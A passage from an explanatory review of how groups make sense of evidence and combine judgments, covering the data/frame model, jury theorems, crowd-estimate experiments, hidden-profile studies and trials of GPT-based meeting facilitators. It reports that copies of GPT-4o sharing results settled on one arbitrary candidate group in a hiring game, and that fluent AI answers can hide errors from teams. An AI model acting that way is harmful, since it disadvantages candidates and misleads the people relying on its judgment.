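| Drowsy and confused since morning | The usual effect of the drug | A common sign of infection at her age |
| Nurses raised her morphine dose last night | The cause | A detail, or the reason she isn't breathing deeply |
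| Blood oxygen down to 89% | She is breathing too little | Infected lung takes up less oxygen |
| Hardly any cough | Morphine suppresses coughing | Older patients often cough little |
| What the team checks next | Her pupils and the drug record | Her temperature and a chest X-ray |

Both frames explain all four facts, but each leads the team to look for different additional facts. A team that is sure about the morphine may never order the X-ray, so the fact that could correct the team would be missing from the chart. Tuomi similarly argues that people need some knowledge before they can collect data, but here the data also shape the knowledge.

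Now a nurse counts 28 breaths a minute. A healthy adult at rest takes 12 to 20, and morphine slows breathing, so the count is evidence against the first frame. The team can abandon that frame, or keep it by supposing that the patient was frightened during the count. If they abandon it, the count doesn't determine what should replace it. Fast breathing and low oxygen fit an infection, but they also fit a blood clot in the lung, a well-known danger after hip surgery that neither column mentions.

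The data/frame model improves on Weick's theory because it accounts for how facts can change people's frames. But it doesn't specify how badly a fact must fit before people should abandon a frame, and at Mann Gulch, facts that didn't fit accumulated for about 45 minutes. The model also explains how one person changes their mind better than it explains how five people with two different frames come to agree.

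### The two loops of intelligence analysis

Computer scientists came to the subject by asking how software could help. Russell and Stefik (1993), in *The Cost Structure of Sensemaking*, wrote that the main problem of information "isn't retrieving it, but making sense of it". They complained that online systems helped only with retrieval, so people did the rest on paper.

In *The Sensemaking Process and Leverage Points for Analyst Technology* (2005), Pirolli and Card analysed the steps of intelligence analysts' work and recordings of people thinking aloud to find points where technology might help. Their model has two loops. In the foraging loop, analysts search for material, filter it and collect whatever looks relevant. In the sensemaking loop, they arrange this material into a pattern, form a hypothesis and check it against the evidence. Analysts repeat both loops many times, because when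 a hypothesis doesn't quite fit, they go back to search for something specific.

*Envisioning Sensemaking in Multi-Human, Multi-Agent Collaborative Knowledge Work* (Guan and Rieh, 2026) describes an imagined financial analyst who gathers trading volumes, prices, economic indicators and news, and sorts them by year. She notices that credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay, tend to widen when share prices in one sector fall. She collects past episodes as evidence and hypothesizes that betting against the sector will be profitable when spreads pass a certain threshold. An AI agent suggests options market data she hadn't considered, and points out that she has ignored the times when spreads widened but share prices did not fall.

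The first suggestion belongs to the foraging loop, and a sophisticated search engine might have made it. The second belongs to the sensemaking loop because it concerns what her evidence supports, and it might stop her from making a bad bet. If AI can reliably do that, it does more than speed up access to information. However, the analyst is fictional, and Guan and Rieh propose a design without testing it.

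They are less happy with how people use AI now. Someone reviewing research literature used to judge the search results, group papers into themes, compare methods and revise the grouping as new papers turned up. With a finished AI synthesis, the reviewer only decides whether the result looks plausible, and can't easily see which sources the AI chose, how it weighed them or what it left out. On this account AI serves both loops, but in the second it does the work in the person's place. The person goes through neither loop and is given the final hypothesis. That may still be worthwhile if the hypothesis is right, but the person is poorly placed to notice if it is wrong, because people who have built an explanation themselves know where it is weak.

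### What people do to check AI's work

Researchers have begun to study how teams judge generative AI output, mostly through interviews. In *Collective Sensemaking in Generative AI Contexts*, Hussain and Sveen (2026) found that teams experimented with the AI repeatedly, relied on rules of thumb, asked whether outputs seemed plausible and refined them afterwards. Team members negotiated these judgments among themselves. The findings closely resemble Weick's list, but the researchers used his framework from the start, so they were likely to find its categories.

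*Quick Build, Careful Check* (2026) describes a setting where careful checking is difficult, a two-day programming contest in central Europe in September 2025 with 90 participants in ten teams. It draws on interviews of about half an hour each with four participants, and the themes included reviewing code line by line and having only a limited ability to verify it. Four interviews are enough to show that both happen, but not how often. The judges also gave marks for skilful use of AI, which may have encouraged more of it than an ordinary workplace would.

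In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6% of university students endorsed verifying AI output, but they reported less growth in their ability to evaluate its accuracy. In interviews, one student described redoing calculations and counts by hand after finding errors, another went back to the original sources, and a third ran the AI's code to see whether it worked. A fourth doubted they could evaluate the output at all and said, "my judgment is not yet that strong". A fifth accepted a wrong answer about tax law and concluded that judging AI output depends on knowing the field. Because people like to report good habits, the share of students who check routinely is probably lower than 91.6%. The students were also mostly describing work they did alone.

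In every successful check, people compared the AI's text with something outside it, such as a source, a count or whether a program ran. The student with the tax question could only judge whether the text sounded right. In the terms of the data/frame model, people who know a field have their own frames, which an AI's answer may contradict, while people new to the field have to assess the answer using the frame it gives them.

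This may be why some software engineering researchers in *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering* (2026) recommended doing a manual analysis, or at least having an idea about the topic, before using AI. One respondent thought that only people who can already do a task well should use AI for it. As a general rule, that would exclude many of the most useful cases, including a patient who wants to understand a diagnosis. Forming a view first is much less restrictive, and a group can easily adopt it as a habit.

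### Fluent text and rival frames

The theory suggests a reason to fear AI that writes well. If people stop looking once they have a plausible account, and a language model can produce one for almost anything in seconds, groups will stop sooner. A clear and coherent explanation is ordinarily some sign that its author has thought the matter through, but AI text is clear and coherent whether the evidence behind it is strong or weak. Guan and Rieh add that people who receive a colleague's AI-assisted work can't tell whether the colleague used AI to help with the analysis or to avoid doing it.

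The argument is weaker than it seems, because people also tell fluent but mistaken stories. The crew at Mann Gulch got their mistaken story from experienced spotters. An AI's account can be both plausible and correct, and this becomes more common as models improve. The danger depends on how often the first account is wrong and how often the group catches the mistake.

A group can lose most of the benefit of a better adviser by questioning it less. Suppose a senior doctor's first explanation is right 70% of the time. Her colleagues know her habits and can hear when she is guessing, so they catch half of her mistakes and end up with the wrong explanation in 15% of cases. Now suppose an AI is right 85% of the time, but its wrong explanations sound as fluent as its right ones, so the team catches only one mistake in ten and ends up wrong in 13.5% of cases. The AI halves the number of wrong first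 explanations but barely reduces the number of wrong final ones. If it were right only 80% of the time, the team would end up wrong in 18% of cases, more often than with the doctor. These figures are made up, and they assume that nobody talks the team out of a correct explanation.

Defenders of AI can reply that the same fluency makes it easy to produce alternative explanations. A human team may take an hour to think of a second explanation, and its members may be reluctant to voice it in front of the person who offered the first. The hospital team could ask an AI for every condition that fits the chart, and it would very likely mention the clot in the lung. It could also make the best case for each explanation and suggest a test to tell them apart. Maitlis, in Butcher's article, recommends that leaders ask which cues they are ignoring because they don't fit the story. An AI can answer that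 sort of question at any hour, without the career risk a colleague might face.

This reply is good, but somebody has to ask for it. A team satisfied with the morphine explanation has no reason to request another, even though it needs one. In Guan and Rieh's design, the AI therefore points out gaps without being asked. When colleagues submit competing interpretations to the shared workspace, the AI keeps them separate, each linked to its evidence, instead of blending them into one summary. A record of who contributed what lets people trace an idea back to its author. The design seems sensible, but only experiments can show whether groups take notice when an AI objects to their view.

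A group with several explanations of a situation still has to decide which one to believe. If an AI makes three explanations sound equally plausible, the group needs a fact that fits only one of them. In the hospital, a scan can show a clot, and the AI is useful partly because it tells the team that a scan is worth ordering. A hiring committee with three plausible explanations for a gap in someone's career can phone a former employer. But the committee has no such check for much of what it has to judge, such as how the person will get on with colleagues in five years, and it may well keep the explanation that came first.

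## When does a group judge better than its members?

The hospital team may not be able to wait for a scan. Suppose its doctors vote to choose between the morphine explanation and the infection. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out when a vote like this is more likely to be right than one doctor's opinion.

Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. The majority then becomes more likely to be right as the group grows (counting only odd-sized groups, to avoid ties), and the probability approaches 100%. If each doctor is right 70% of the time, three doctors are all right in 34.3% of cases and exactly two are right in 44.1%, so the majority is right in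 78.4%. With eleven doctors, the majority is right in 92.2%.

A majority can also be less accurate than its members. If each doctor is right only 40% of the time, the majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and adding more doctors lowers that figure further.

### Voters who share a source

If several doctors have read the same chart, their votes may not be independent, even if they vote by secret ballot without comparing notes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), votes aren't necessarily independent just because no voter influences another. Shared evidence, shared training or even a noisy room can push several people towards the same error.

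Suppose nine charts in ten are fair, and each doctor reads them correctly 75% of the time. The tenth is misleading, and each doctor reads it correctly only 25% of the time. Each doctor is right 70% of the time overall, but the majority is right less often than it would be under Condorcet's assumptions.

| Number of doctors | Majority right, if errors are independent | Majority right, if one chart in ten misleads |
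|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 77.5% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 87.3% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 90.0% |

Adding more doctors cannot raise the group's accuracy above 90%, because a large majority will be wrong about nearly every misleading chart. Voting still helps a lot, but after the first dozen or so doctors, the hospital would gain more from a test that exposed misleading charts than from extra votes.

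The doctors in this example err independently once the kind of chart is fixed, so a theorist can restore independence by considering only one kind of chart. But the doctors are usually wrong on the misleading charts, which breaks Condorcet's other assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence. It rejects the claim that huge groups become infallible and defends the weaker claim that larger groups tend to be more reliable.

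An AI that all the doctors consult before voting is another source they share. It may make each doctor right more often but still limit how often the majority can be right.

### Why an average can beat the people in it

Many group judgments are numbers, such as a budget or a probability. For these there is an exact rule, the diversity prediction theorem, which Scott Page set out in the 2007 book *The Difference*:

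group's squared error = average squared error of the members − variance of their estimates

The group's estimate is the plain average, and the variance is the average squared distance of the members' estimates from it. Each member's error equals the group's error plus that member's distance from the group's average. Squaring and averaging these sums makes the cross terms vanish, because distances from an average add up to zero, and leaves the group's squared error plus the variance. The theorem therefore holds for any set of estimates, with no assumption about independence or skill. Since a variance can't be negative, the group's squared error is never larger than its members' average squared error.

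Adding a wild guess raises the variance, but it can raise the members' average error by more, so the theorem doesn't imply that a group should seek disagreement for its own sake.

Suppose four apple growers estimate a harvest that will turn out to be 100 tonnes. They say 70, 90, 120 and 140, an average of 105. Then an AI suggests 112, and each grower moves their estimate halfway towards it.

| | Before the advice | After the advice |
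|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 70, 90, 120, 140 | 91, 101, 116, 126 |
| Group's average | 105 | 108.5 |
| Members' average squared error | 750 | 253.5 |
| Variance | 725 | 181.25 |
| Group's squared error | 25 | 72.25 |

The advice brought every grower closer to the truth but moved the group's estimate further from it. At first two growers were too low and two were too high, so their errors nearly cancelled. The advice raised the low estimates a lot and lowered the high ones only a little.

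If the AI had advised a different number *a*, the group's average would have moved to (105 + *a*)/2, and its squared error would have been ((*a* − 95)/2)². That is below the original 25 only if *a* is between 85 and 105. The best advice is 95, because the group started 5 tonnes too high. Advice of 86 would therefore improve the average despite being 14 tonnes off, while advice of 106, which is only 6 tonnes off, would make the average less accurate.

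The growers can't know whether their estimate is too high or too low when they make it, so they can't use the rule. Over many harvests, the outlook is better than the example suggests. If the AI's errors are unrelated to the group's, moving halfway towards the AI's estimate helps the group on average, as long as the AI's average squared error is less than three times the group's. In the example, the AI's squared error was 144 and the group's was 25. The AI was more accurate than three of the four growers, but much less accurate than the average of all four.

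In *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, Pilgrim and Becker (2024) give a general equation in which the change in the members' average error equals the change in the group's error plus the change in variance. Here that is −496.5 = 47.25 − 543.75. When people's estimates grow more alike, the members' average error always falls by more than the group's error, or rises by less. They checked this against 2,236 trials from six published datasets, and estimates grew more alike in 90% of the trials. They conclude that individuals improve under nearly all conditions, even when groups get worse.

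Whether the advice did harm depends on who acts on the estimates. If the four growers run separate farms and each orders their own crates, everyone is better off. If they place one order for the cooperative, based on their average, the advice has cost them money.

### Twenty people who are worth three

The harvest was a single question. Over many questions, what matters is how far people tend to make the same mistakes on the same cases, which is their error correlation, *r*. At 0 their errors are unrelated, and at 1 they rise and fall together. Suppose *n* people each make errors with variance *s*², no shared tendency to guess high or low, and the same correlation between every pair. The error of their average then has the variance

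*s*²/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*rs*²

This comes from pairing each person's error with everyone's, including their own. The *n* pairings of an error with itself each contribute *s*², and the rest each contribute *rs*². The variance of the average is the mean of these contributions over all *n*² pairings.

The first term shrinks as the group grows, but the second approaches *rs*². For 20 people with *r* = 0.3, the formula gives 0.05*s*² + 0.285*s*² = 0.335*s*², about the same as the 0.333*s*² for three independent people. Even an infinitely large group with the same correlation would be equivalent to only three and a third independent people.

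AI advice can lower the individual error variance in this formula while raising the correlation. Suppose the 20 people start with *r* = 0.1, so the variance of their average is 0.145*s*². They then all start using the same AI, which halves each person's error variance but raises the correlation to 0.3. The variance of the average becomes half of 0.335*s*², or about 0.168*s*², so the group is less accurate even though every member is more accurate. If the correlation had risen only to 0.2, the variance would have fallen to 0.12*s*² and the group would have been more accurate. The break-even correlation is about 0.25.

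The mathematics doesn't settle whether a shared AI helps a group. That depends on how much the AI improves people's judgment and how much more alike it makes their errors, which experiments on shared AI advice have begun to measure. People's ideas can become more alike without an equal rise in the error correlation *r*, since people also become more alike when they all get the answer right.

### When does influence help?

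Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles, answered each question five times and were paid for accuracy. For two questions the students learned nothing about the others' answers, for two they saw the group's average after each round, and for two they saw everyone's answers.

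Seeing other people's answers made the students' estimates converge without significantly improving the group's accuracy. The truth often ended up near the edge of the remaining range, so an outsider who took the cluster as a guide would have been misled. The students also became more confident. This effect seems the most worrying for a committee, because its members may take their agreement as evidence when they have only copied one another.

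The word "undermine" in the title is a little strong. The groups' errors did not rise, and under some conditions they fell slightly. By the diversity prediction theorem, if the variance falls and the group's error stays the same, the members' average error must have fallen. So Lorenz and colleagues' students probably became better individual judges, while their groups remained about as accurate as before.

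*The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (2014) cites earlier work on the Delphi method in which feedback in the form of statistics or arguments improved accuracy. In this method, people answer anonymous questionnaires, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied who influences whom by recruiting people online in groups of 40 to estimate things like the calories in a meal or the share of a crowd wearing hats. In 13 groups everyone had equal standing. Each person saw the average answer of four others and could revise twice. The error of the group's average fell from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations (based on people's first answers), and it fell in 12 of the 13 groups. The spread of answers fell much further, from 0.96 to 0.55.

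Equal influence alone can't explain the gain, because the average doesn't change if everyone moves the same share of the way towards it. But as Pilgrim and Becker note, more accurate people tend to give less weight to what others think. Suppose the grower who said 90, the most accurate of the four, keeps that estimate while the other three move halfway to the average of 105. The new estimates are 87.5, 90, 112.5 and 122.5. Because the most accurate grower didn't move, the average falls to about 103, and the group's squared error falls from 25 to under 10.

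A group can defer too much to its most accurate member. If all four growers had adopted the best member's 90, their squared error would have risen to 100. Even the most accurate person in a group may be less accurate than the group's average, and in Becker and colleagues' experiment only about 35% of people started out closer to the truth than their group's average was.

Becker and colleagues also arranged 13 groups as a star, in which 39 people saw the estimate of one person in the middle, who saw their average. A group like this depends heavily on the middle person's own estimate. An AI that everyone consults is in much the same position as that person. When the growers moved halfway to its advice, the AI's answer had half the weight in the final average and each grower's estimate had an eighth. But unlike the person in the middle, an ordinary AI adviser answers without first hearing what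 the group thinks.

Concentrated influence can improve a group's judgment. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants to find out why earlier results conflicted. Equal influence worked better when people's first estimates followed a bell curve. But when most estimates were low and a few were enormous, which was the more common pattern in the data, groups did better if some members had more influence. A few huge guesses can badly skew a plain average, but any one member is unlikely to have made one of them.

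The Zurich students' first guesses of Switzerland's population density averaged 2,644 inhabitants per square kilometre, when the true figure was 184. The median (the middle guess) was 130. A group whose average is this distorted could therefore take the median and wouldn't need to give anybody, human or AI, extra influence.

### Agreeing too early

In the cases so far, members already had opinions to combine. But members often form their opinions as they go, by seeing how their own and their colleagues' attempts turn out. Gao and Bai (2025), in *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning*, studied this with a hiring game. Ten managers repeatedly chose between ten groups of candidates, which in the human version differed only in the colour of an icon. After each hire they learned whether it had succeeded. Some managers saw only their own results, and others saw the results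 of all ten.

When one colour was best, the online participants who shared results earned 17% more than those who worked alone, because they found that colour sooner. There were 2,000 online participants in all. When all ten colours were equally good, sharing did not lead to more successful hires, but the managers still settled on a favourite. In over 78% of these games, one colour received more than half the hires in the last round.

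This can happen even if no manager is prejudiced or careless. Suppose hires of every colour succeed half the time, but the first two blue hires succeed and the first two red hires fail. Managers who share results all turn to blue. Later failures bring blue's record down towards half, but nobody hires red again, so red's record stays at zero. Managers who work alone have different runs of luck, so one may give up on red while another comes to favour it.

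Gao and Bai found the same pattern with simulated managers that updated their beliefs by the rules of probability. It was strongest with ten copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. When the copies shared results, they gave about 80% of their hires to one group. When they did not, they gave each group between 5% and 15%. Newer models may explore more. However, *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (2025) argues that language models can develop new biases as well as repeat those in their training data.

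Another version of the paper, *Rational Social Learning Makes Group Hiring More Efficient and Biased*, adds hiring professionals and reports the same two effects. The game is far from real hiring, where managers read applications and interview people. Gao and Bai expect ordinary prejudice to increase the bias. In their simulations, more optimistic starting beliefs and strategies that explored more each reduced the bias but did not remove it.

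Measuring accuracy would not reveal this failure, because the managers who shared results did as well as the others by their own measure, hiring just as many good workers. The failure harmed the candidates of the other nine colours, and the managers came to believe in a difference that didn't exist. If all the managers in a company relied on one assistant that remembered everybody's past hires, they would resemble Gao and Bai's connected groups, though the experiments did not test such an assistant.

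### What the models take as given

In each of these models and experiments, someone has already chosen the question. Condorcet's voters receive two options, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry limits jury theorems to decisions that can be correct or incorrect. Lorenz and colleagues chose to ask for the number of registered murders, which differs from the number that took place. Gao and Bai's managers did not have to discuss what makes a hire successful, because the game defined success for them.

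If the patient in the hospital vote has a blood clot in her lung, neither option on the ballot is right, and 101 doctors can do no better than three. The team needs someone to say that the list is incomplete, but the formulas have no term for that contribution. If an AI suggested a clot, the formulas would treat the suggestion as one more estimate to average or one more source of correlated error, even though it added an option nobody had considered.

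Assessing a group's judgment is harder still when its members disagree about what they want. The cooperative can average its members' estimates of how much fuel replanting would save, and the diversity prediction theorem applies to the result. It can also average how much each member would pay to keep the old trees, but there is no true value for that average to be close to, so the growers can't use the theorem to tell whether they have judged well.

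## Can an AI facilitator help a group use what its members already know?

Votes and averages combine people's conclusions but not the facts behind them. If only one member knows the fact that would change everyone's mind, no voting rule will reveal it, so the group has to talk. Groups handle these discussions badly, and researchers have begun to test whether an AI facilitator can help by steering them.

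### Why groups miss what they already know

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked students in groups of four to choose a student body president from three invented candidates. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, B and C had four of each, and the rest of their points were neutral. When every member had read all the points, 83% of groups chose A.

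Other groups had the same facts between them, but no member had them all. Each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of its good points, a different two for each person. In one version, each member also read all of B's good points and just one of its bad ones. Stasser and Titus warned the students that their colleagues might know things they didn't, but only 18% of these groups chose A. Discussion didn't help in this version, as 25% of the students preferred A beforehand and 20% did afterwards.

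The explanation starts with the fact that people mention only some of what they know. Suppose each student mentions any given fact with a probability of 30%. A fact known to one student then has a 30% chance of coming up. A fact known to all four has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴), because any of them might raise it. On average, the group hears this:

| | Good points mentioned | Bad points mentioned | Balance |
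|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 2.4 of 8 | 3.0 of 4 | −0.6 |
| Candidate B | 3.0 of 4 | 1.2 of 4 | +1.8 |

If every fact came up, A would lead B by four points. In this discussion B leads by more than two points, although nobody has hidden anything or argued unfairly.

People also tend to argue for the candidate they already prefer. Stasser and Titus asked students, before and after the discussion, to write down what they remembered. In the groups with divided facts, students remembered more of the winning candidate's good points afterwards, although most had already read those points. The candidate with the most supporters at the start usually won. When three of four members agreed beforehand, their candidate won in 24 of 25 groups.

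Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) describe two further causes in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* Groups often negotiate over members' initial preferences, for instance by taking a quick vote, without going through the facts. People also trust a fact more when a colleague can confirm it, which nobody can do when only one person knows it.

Stasser and Titus expected groups to do better if their members leaned towards different wrong candidates, because disagreement would make them examine the evidence. These groups chose A in 12% of cases, against 24% for groups whose members leaned towards the same wrong candidate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Initial support for A seems to have mattered more. All seven groups that chose A when the facts were divided began with at least two members who favoured A.

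Better motivation doesn't solve the problem. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, researchers gave members the same preferences and paid them for choosing well, but groups still chose the inferior option most of the time. Jarrett (2009) reports a meta-analysis of 72 studies and 4,795 groups that found groups spent most of their time discussing facts members already shared.

### What older meeting software achieved

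Researchers have been trying software on this problem since the 1980s, when they began building group decision support systems. These let people in a meeting type comments at the same time, often anonymously, and vote on screen. They should help with a hidden profile, since nobody has to wait for a turn or contradict a superior aloud.

In *Information Exchange and Use in Group Decision Making* (1996), Alan Dennis gave groups a hidden profile, a task in which members must pool what each of them knows to find the best option. Groups that simply talked exchanged only a small part of their information and made poor decisions. The subtitle, "You Can Lead a Group to Information, But You Can't Make It Think", is a caution against expecting too much from software that only brings out facts.

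In *An Experiment Assessing Group Support System and Facilitator Effects on Meeting Outcomes*, groups with a skilled human facilitator had better discussions and felt more cohesive, while groups with only group support software did not. However, neither the facilitators nor the software significantly affected how well the groups performed.

The older software could collect comments, but it could not follow a conversation and notice that a member had stopped contributing. In 1993 the specialists Phillips and Phillips wrote that computers could not perform a facilitator's key functions, such as observing a group and intervening. LLMs can now do at least some of this. They are also much cheaper than professional facilitators, who typically charge $1,500 to $3,000 a day in the United States.

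### More facts, but no better decisions

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, 281 groups of five had ten minutes to decide which of three fictional cities should host an event like the Olympics. Each member saw about half of 30 facts about the cities, such as "strong culture of sports and fitness". The researchers scored each good fact as +1 and each bad one as −1. On the full set, Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But on each member's own facts, Myloria scored 3 and Eldoron only 1 or 2, so all five members began with a reason to prefer the same wrong city.

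Some groups had no help, and some saw a reminder at the start that people might have different information. Others had a facilitator, either a sixth participant or GPT-4o. Both kinds of facilitator had the same instructions to make sure everyone shared what they knew and to keep track of pros and cons. They saw only the facts about the cities that came up in the chat. GPT-4o sent a message every 90 seconds and whenever somebody asked it a question.

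| | No help | Reminder | Human facilitator | AI facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups in which every member shared a fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Groups whose shared facts, if counted, favoured Eldoron | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| Groups that chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

The AI clearly got people talking. Its groups brought out about three more facts than unaided groups while sending a similar number of messages. The quietest members contributed more, probably because the AI called on people by name. It did so in 68% of its messages, against 25% for the human facilitators. (These were ordinary participants, so the comparison shows little about what a professional would have achieved.)

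But the groups did not decide better, and the small differences in the last row are well within chance. This is surprising because Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found that only the amount of unshared information that groups discussed affected the quality of their decisions. One reason is that the extra facts barely raised the share of groups that had mentioned enough to identify Eldoron by counting, from 60% without help to 63% with the AI.

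The larger problem was that groups did not choose the city their own facts favoured. A point for or against Myloria had 86% more influence on the choice between the two cities than a point about Eldoron. All five members had arrived preferring Myloria, and the researchers suggest that this preference may have affected how they used what they heard. Another possibility is that bringing out facts left less time to think about them. The AI sent an average of seven messages of 79 words each, which is about 550 words to read in a ten-minute discussion. Participants found it more distracting than the human facilitators.

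The groups may also have been right. Eldoron is best only if all the facts matter equally, and members had to judge for themselves how good or bad each one was. A committee that cared more about Myloria's eager volunteers than about Eldoron's comfortable breezes might have had a good reason for its choice.

### A facilitator that chose when to speak

Córdova and colleagues designed a more selective facilitator for their hiring committees. Every ten seconds, their system checked the chat for new messages. When it found one, GPT-5 read the conversation and scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how helpful each would be at that moment. The system intervened only if the highest score was above 70. The scoring guide reserved 60 to 70 for a moderate need and 80 to 100 for a strong one, so in practice the system intervened only when the need was rated strong.

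| | What raised the score | What the message did | Participants who saw it, private / shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Several topics at once, repeated points, or a question about what the group had covered | Listed the ratings mentioned so far and counted them for each candidate | 98% / 100% |
| Nudge | One or two people dominating, or a member who was silent or spoke only in generalities | Invited a member to say more about particular attributes | 22% / 59% |
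| Objection | Quick agreement without a look at alternatives | Named the favourite and made the case for a rival | 56% / 76% |

The score fell if the group had just started talking or had recently received the same kind of message. Once the system had picked an intervention, GPT-5 wrote a message of under 75 words. If anyone posted in the meantime, the system discarded the message and started again with the updated chat. This was meant to avoid interrupting a useful exchange, which is harder for a facilitator that speaks every 90 seconds. The objections followed earlier experiments by Chiang and others, in which an LLM played devil's advocate.

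The facilitator did not know the candidates' ratings, but its instructions included which kinds of fact each member held. The shared facilitator, for example, knew that one member had information about funding and another about teaching. The instructions told it not to reveal which information was private, but it could still use this knowledge to decide what to ask. A real chairperson often knows this sort of thing too, for example that a company's finance director probably knows about the budget. A facilitator that joined a meeting of strangers with no briefing would have a harder job.

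The assistant also made part of the decision for the group, because its summaries counted each candidate's exceptional ratings, and that count determined which candidate was best. If the members had shared enough facts, the summary gave them the answer. Counting is a reasonable job for an assistant, since people in a fast text chat may well lose count, but real hiring decisions can rarely be made by counting.

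### How often did the committees agree on the wrong person?

Only a unanimous vote for the best candidate counted as correct. Facilitated committees were much more likely to vote unanimously for some candidate, so it matters how often they agreed on the wrong one.

Córdova and colleagues don't print that number, but it can be calculated from their other results. They report that the odds of a unanimous vote were 4.11 times higher with a private facilitator and 4.75 times higher with a shared one. Given the margins of error, only one set of results fits these figures: 23 of 46 committees were unanimous in the comparison group, 37 of 46 with a private facilitator, and 38 of 46 with a shared one. The odds are then even in the comparison group, 37 to 9 (4.11) with a private facilitator, and 38 to 8 (4.75) with a shared one. Subtraction then gives the number of wrong votes.

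| Committees, out of 46 | No facilitator | Private facilitator | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and right | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous and wrong | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Split | 23 | 9 | 8 |
| Unanimous votes that were right | 65% | 70% | 68% |

The facilitators made committees much more likely to agree, but those that agreed were hardly more likely to be right. If unanimous committees with a facilitator had been right at the same rate as those without one, about 24 or 25 would have chosen correctly, and 26 did. So nearly all of the improvement in correct choices came from more committees agreeing.

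The facilitators may have done more than wear down the last dissenter. Committees with a private facilitator cast 14 more unanimous votes than the unaided committees, 11 of them right, and those with a shared facilitator cast 15 more, also with 11 right. If the additional committees had agreed on a candidate at random, only about a third would have been right. Either facts from the discussion or a majority that already favoured the best candidate steered them towards that person.

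The facilitators' advantage may be smaller for hiring committees that decide by majority. If most of the 23 unaided committees that split had two votes for the best candidate, majority rule would have led them to the right choice, and most of the advantage would disappear. If few of them did, much of it would remain. Córdova and colleagues do not report how the votes divided in those committees.

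In 15 unaided committees, all three members had enough facts after the discussion to work out the answer, counting both their own sheets and everything in the chat, yet only nine of those committees chose the right person. Such committees did not need more information. With a private facilitator, 10 of the 12 committees in this position were right, and with a shared one, 13 of 19 were. This is the experiment's most direct evidence that a facilitator helps people use facts they already have, but the numbers are too small to be more than a hint. In another 19 committees, no member had enough facts to single out the best candidate. Seven of these voted unanimously for that person anyway, and six of the seven had a facilitator.

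### Why do the two experiments disagree?

In the cities experiment, groups with the AI facilitator chose the best city 9 percentage points less often than unaided groups. A rough calculation puts the true effect between 23 points worse and 6 points better, so the facilitator could have helped a little without the researchers detecting it. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between this result and the 24-point gain in the hiring experiment.

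The members' starting positions are a plausible explanation. In the cities experiment, all five members' facts favoured the same wrong city. In the hiring experiment, each member's facts favoured a different candidate, so every committee began with one member who had a reason to argue for the best candidate and two who could not simply outvote that person because they disagreed with each other. The student president groups showed that early supporters of the right option help, but disagreement between two wrong options is not enough. Similarly, seven of Zercher and colleagues' 25 unaided teams chose correctly, and in six of those at least one member had preferred the right candidate from the start.

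A facilitator may be able to strengthen such a person's position by repeating their facts in a summary, and by raising an objection that reopens the question if the other two settle on somebody else. When all the members prefer the same wrong option, the group has no such person. An objection might still help, but it can use only facts that someone has mentioned. Córdova and colleagues suggest making the task harder in future studies by aligning members' first preferences.

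The counting rule is probably the other major difference. The hiring committees knew what made a candidate best and could check a count against the chat, while the sporting committees had to weigh factors such as breezes and traffic against each other. Jarrett reports that groups did better on problems with a correct answer than on ones that called for a consensus opinion. GPT-4o also had instructions to track pros and cons, but a tally is less persuasive when the group hasn't agreed that every item counts equally.

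The hiring experiment also had several advantages. Its facilitator used GPT-5, a much stronger model than GPT-4o, could choose between three kinds of message, and spoke only when it judged that a message would help. The hiring groups had three members instead of five, which makes it easier to notice that somebody hasn't spoken.

Finally, the researchers counted success differently. In the cities experiment, the majority's answer counted as the group's choice. Córdova and colleagues might have found a smaller effect if they had counted majorities, and a facilitator that encouraged agreement might have seemed more useful in the cities experiment if groups had needed to be unanimous. No experiment has changed these things one at a time. Giving the newer facilitator to the cities groups and recording every vote would answer several of the questions.

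So far, facilitation seems most likely to help when somebody in the group already leans toward the right option and everyone agrees on what makes an option good. Many real committees are in this position, but they can't be sure in advance that any member leans the right way.

### When the AI holds some of the facts

Neither of these AI facilitators had any facts of its own, but workplace assistants can often read the files. Zercher and colleagues compared teams whose AI had all the relevant facts with teams whose AI had only some of them. The 215 students worked in 81 teams, each choosing one of four candidates for a job as a long-distance pilot. The students memorised their facts and then discussed the choice face to face for up to half an hour. Some teams also had a laptop with a chatbot called Alex, which ran on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The students knew that Alex had relevant information,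 but not how much.

| | Members | Unshared facts mentioned | Chose the right candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | Three people | 39% | 28% |
| AI with every fact | Three people and Alex | 79% | 68% |
| AI with some of the facts | Two people and Alex | 58% | 29% |

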